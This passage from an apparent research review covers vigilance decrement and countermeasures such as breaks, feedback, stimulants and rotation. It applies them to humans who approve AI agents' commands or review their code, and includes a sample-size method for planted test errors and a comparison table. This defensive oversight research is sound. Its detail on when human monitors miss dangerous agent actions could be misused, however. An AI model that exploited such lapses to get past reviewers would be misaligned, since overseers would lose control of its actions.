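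Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues found in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (2016) that a hard task can help even when it resembles the watch. Their participants either continued a visual watch, rested in the middle of it, or switched to a different visual task. Responses slowed less after the rest or the other task than they did with continuous watching. Participants rated the other task as more demanding than the watch but less boring, which may be why it helped. Detection was the same in all three groups, so the benefit was limited to speed.

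*The impact of breaks on sustained attention* supports the same conclusion. Rees, Wiggins and colleagues (2017) had 87 students control a simulated, partly automated railway for two periods of 20 minutes. Students who took any of five kinds of break between the periods performed better in the second period than students who took none. All the students had to intervene often, so the experiment shows less about people waiting for a rare failure.

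Two other experiments give weaker support for breaks. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering* (Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki, 2025), 45 students had to press a key for every digit except 3. Halfway through, some watched a landscape film for three minutes, some did a different task and some carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only among those who carried on. However, the difference between that group and the film group could be due to chance (p = 0.10), and mind-wandering increased over time in all three groups.

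*'I need a break'* (Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2021) compared people who chose how long to rest, people given a break they had not chosen, and people given no break. Detection declined in all three groups. Those who chose their break length raised fewer false alarms afterward because they had become more cautious, which is not an improvement if they also missed more signals.

### Break length and content

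Very short breaks can reduce the vigilance decrement if they come often. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched a clocklike dial for double steps and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As time passed without a break, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the light more slowly. With a 30-second break every five minutes, both declines were much smaller. In the early 1960s, Bergum and Lehr found that two ten-minute breaks during a 90-minute watch also improved detection.

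Longer breaks seem to help more at first, but the extra benefit may not last. In another experiment, 71 people listened for tones that became quieter at the end, in three 15-minute blocks separated by breaks of one, five or ten minutes. They responded about 50 milliseconds faster after the first break and about 40 milliseconds faster after the second. The ten-minute breaks produced the largest improvement and then the fastest decline. On average, people slowed to their pre-break speed within five to seven minutes, with no clear difference between break lengths.

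That estimate is rough because people varied widely, and it concerns speed rather than misses. Break length had no effect on the hit rate, which fell from block to block despite the breaks. If the benefit of a break fades within minutes, a watcher who rests every 20 minutes will spend most of the watch without it. The same resting time would then be better spent on frequent short pauses. Pauses in watching take up about 9% of the working time under Jenkins's schedule and at least a third under the European rule for airport screeners.

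Being able to stop watching during a break probably matters more than what people do in it. Helton and Russell point out that people who do not know when a break will end have to keep monitoring for the task to resume. A countdown or a fixed time avoids this. Experiments have had mixed results on whether easy or demanding activities are better, but none of them supports filling the break with another monitoring task.

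Breaks are also riskier in some jobs than in others. A radar operator who looks away may miss a submarine, while a 30-second break from reviewing code only delays the code. The benefits of breaks have been less clear in real work than in the laboratory. X-ray screeners performed no better with breaks in an hour-long experiment, and mammogram readers called back more women for further tests after a break but did not detect measurably more cancers.

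### Feedback on hits and misses

In Mackworth's study, feedback over a loudspeaker kept detection steady for two hours, but researchers cannot tell why from the hit rate. Feedback may teach people what signals look like, which would raise their sensitivity. It may also keep them paying attention, or just make them more willing to report a signal.

The difference would matter a great deal to someone who approves an AI agent's commands. Suppose a reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.93. If feedback makes the reviewer readier to refuse but no better at recognizing danger, the reviewer will have to refuse about 18% of harmless commands to refuse half of the dangerous ones. To refuse half of the dangerous commands and still only 3% of the harmless ones, the reviewer would need a d′ of about 1.88, twice the original.

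In the baggage-search experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as hits, which suggests that participants became more willing to report a target. But the bursts also made targets more common, so feedback may not have caused the change.

Robison and colleagues concluded that periodic feedback and cognitive ability together reduce the decrement. But some false-alarm rates in their data were zero, so it is hard to tell whether feedback preserved sensitivity or kept people from becoming more cautious.

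The most relevant evidence for people who review AI output comes from the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their own results. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain the improvement. If the feedback helped mainly by making people suspect a trap, the effect might fade after a long time without finding a defect.

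An employer who uses planted test items to give feedback should tell reviewers about their false alarms as well as their misses. Hearing only about misses would encourage them to refuse too much.

### Stimulants and brain stimulation

Caffeine and modafinil, a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness, can substantially reduce the vigilance decrement but do not eliminate it, according to Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*. They add that a drug might only postpone or slow the decline without raising the level people can sustain. A drug that postponed the decline by 20 minutes would help a lot on a half-hour watch but very little on a four-hour one.

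Stimulants also counter the vigilance decrement in animals. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine reversed it in two-year-old rats, and caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders. Animals do not expect these drugs to make them alert, so the drugs themselves must be responsible, as amphetamine was in Mackworth's experiment. However, animal experiments cannot show how much caffeine a human reviewer would need or how long it would work.

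When people who drink coffee every day have to give it up before an experiment, those who receive caffeine may do better only because it relieves their withdrawal. Caffeine and modafinil can also disturb sleep, and lack of sleep seems to make the vigilance decrement worse, so a drug that helps late in one shift could worsen performance in the next. An experiment that lasts an hour would not measure this effect.

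Electrical brain stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. People can often feel the current, so a fair test must give the comparison group a convincing imitation. For an employer, it is useful to compare stimulation with a short rest or a cup of coffee, which are easier to provide.

### Shorter watches and rotation

Sharpe and colleagues write that the field has no agreed limits based on vigilance research for how long a person should monitor without a break. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding research that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes, which would make even the airports' 20-minute limit too long. But the airport screeners' performance fell by only a few percentage points at most in 20 minutes, so a single limit for all jobs would be too short for some and too long for others.

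They also say that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance in many of these studies. But they rely on partial eta squared, which leaves out stable differences between people when a study tests the same people repeatedly. It can therefore be very high even when those differences matter more than time on task, as they did among the airport screeners.

Rotation shortens each watch without leaving anyone idle. Sharpe and colleagues recommend that researchers compare it with other approaches in realistic simulations. The closest evidence so far comes from experiments in which people changed tasks. In Helton and Russell's larger experiment, people who switched to watching for letters responded more slowly when they returned to the ovals, while those who remembered letters barely slowed. An analyst may therefore get little relief from moving between two screens of alerts,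 and more from spending part of the shift on a different kind of work.

With rotation, a reviewer who takes over halfway through an agent's work may also not know what it did earlier, a problem that laboratory tasks do not include. Hossain and colleagues found in their experiment that people approved more unsafe requests when they lacked this information. Changing reviewers only between tasks would avoid much of this problem.

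### How to test a remedy in a real review queue

An employer can plant known errors among reviewers' real work to test whether their vigilance declines during a session and whether a remedy helps. The software should choose each error's position at random before the session starts, so that the employer does not mistake haste for a decline in vigilance. Early and late errors also need to be equally hard to spot.

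A planted error must not cause harm if the reviewer misses it. For permission prompts, the software can display a dangerous command while the agent waits or runs a harmless one, as in Anthropic's study. For code, the software must remove the planted defect before the change is merged. Reviewers should know that some items are tests, but not which ones. A second person should check a sample of the real items that reviewers refuse, to estimate the false-alarm rate.

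The number of planted errors depends on the size of the effect. To compare detection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

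If reviewers catch 17% of errors early in a session and 5% late, as Anthropic's testers did, the employer needs about 105 planted errors early in sessions and another 105 late. A team of 20 people who each work two sessions a day, with one planted error per session, would produce that many in just over five days.

Testing a remedy takes longer. If the remedy prevented the whole decline, late detection would be 17% with it and 5% without it, and 105 late errors in each condition would again be enough. If it prevented only half the decline, late detection would rise from 5% to 11%, and the employer would need about 320 late errors in each condition. Adding an equal number of early errors, to keep the positions unpredictable, brings the total to 1,280 errors, or 32 working days for the same team.

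These figures assume that each result is independent, but one reviewer's results tend to resemble each other. If half the team used the remedy and half did not, each person would contribute 32 late errors. Even a correlation of 0.05 between one person's results would then multiply the number needed by about 2.6. Having everyone work with the remedy on randomly chosen days and without it on the others is more efficient. This design suits breaks, whose effects fade quickly, better than feedback or training, whose effects may carry over to the next day.

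The employer should also account for the time that pauses take. Reviewers who pause every five minutes but still have to finish the same queue by evening may rush, which could cancel the benefit.

### Comparison of countermeasures

Researchers tested five of the countermeasures below in experiments where people checked an AI agent's actions or code. These experiments don't show whether any of the five slows the decline in a reviewer's vigilance within a session.

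| Countermeasure | Measure | Effect | Setting | Participants reviewed AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of rest after each half hour (Mackworth) | Signals detected | Roughly constant for two hours | Laboratory | No |
| 30-second pause every five minutes (Jenkins) | Detection and speed | Much smaller declines | Laboratory | No |
| Rest of under two minutes (Helton and Russell, 2015) | A′ and speed | Both improved | Laboratory | No |
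| Brief task switches (Ariga and Lleras; Helton and Russell, 2012) | Decline during the watch | Prevented in the first study, unchanged in the second | Laboratory | No |
| A different, demanding task (Ralph and colleagues) | Detection and speed | Less slowing, same detection | Laboratory | No |
| Five kinds of break (Rees and colleagues) | Performance after the break | Better than with no break | Railway simulator | No |
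| Choice of break length (Waldfogle and colleagues) | Detection and false alarms | Still declined; more caution | Laboratory | No |
| Ten-minute break every 20 minutes (Buser and colleagues) | Screening performance | No difference; less distress | Experiment with professional screeners | No |
| Stints of about 20 minutes instead of up to 60 (Buser and colleagues) | Planted threats detected | 85.7% against 85.5% | Airport | No |
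| Breaks from reading mammograms (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | Recalls and cancers detected | More recalls, no measurable change in cancers | Screening program | No |
| Opposite reading orders (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | Cancers detected | No significant difference | Screening program | No |
| Feedback after every signal (Mackworth) | Signals detected | Steady for two hours | Laboratory | No |
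| Bursts of frequent targets with feedback (Wolfe) | Rare targets detected | More hits and more false alarms | Laboratory | No |
| Frequent planted targets without such bursts (Wolfe) | Rare targets detected | No improvement | Laboratory | No |
| Telephone request for more effort (Mackworth) | Signals detected | Full recovery for half an hour | Laboratory | No |
| Advance warning to be alert (Mackworth) | Signals detected | No effect | Laboratory | No |
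| Amphetamine (Mackworth) | Signals detected | Steady for two hours | Laboratory | No |
| Caffeine and modafinil (Sharpe and colleagues) | Vigilance decrement | Substantially smaller | Summary of earlier research | No |
| Threat of one large loss (Esterman and colleagues) | d′ over ten minutes | No significant decline in practiced participants | Laboratory | No |
| Chance to leave early (Drody and colleagues) | Signals detected | Slower decline | Laboratory and online | No |
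| Brighter signal (Mackworth) | Radar echoes detected | Hardly any decline | Laboratory | No |
| Slower event rate (Sawyer and colleagues) | Matches detected | 89% against 66% | Simulated security alerts | No |
| Ten minutes of manual control (Parasuraman and colleagues) | Automation failures detected | From about 35% to 62%, then fading | Flight simulator | No |
| General-knowledge questions (Mishler and Chen) | Hazards detected | Smaller decline | Video of an automated drive | No |
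| Gaze camera with alerts (NTSB) | None | Not measured | Test cars on public roads | No |
| AI-supported mammogram reading (Gommers and colleagues) | Share of cancers detected | 80.5% against 73.8% | Screening program | In part |
| Results shown halfway through (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Silent defects fixed | From 28% to 51%, perhaps partly from practice | Coding experiment | Yes |
| More information in each prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | Unsafe requests approved | 24% against 55% | Experiment with volunteers | Yes |
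| Fewer prompts (Yan) | Overreaching actions refused | 54% against 60%, not significant | Simulated assistant | Yes |
| Rules set in advance (Yan) | Overreaching actions stopped | About 40%, against 60% with every prompt shown | Simulated assistant | Yes |
| Automated check of commands (Anthropic) | Dangerous commands caught | 89%, against 14% for people | Coding test | Yes |
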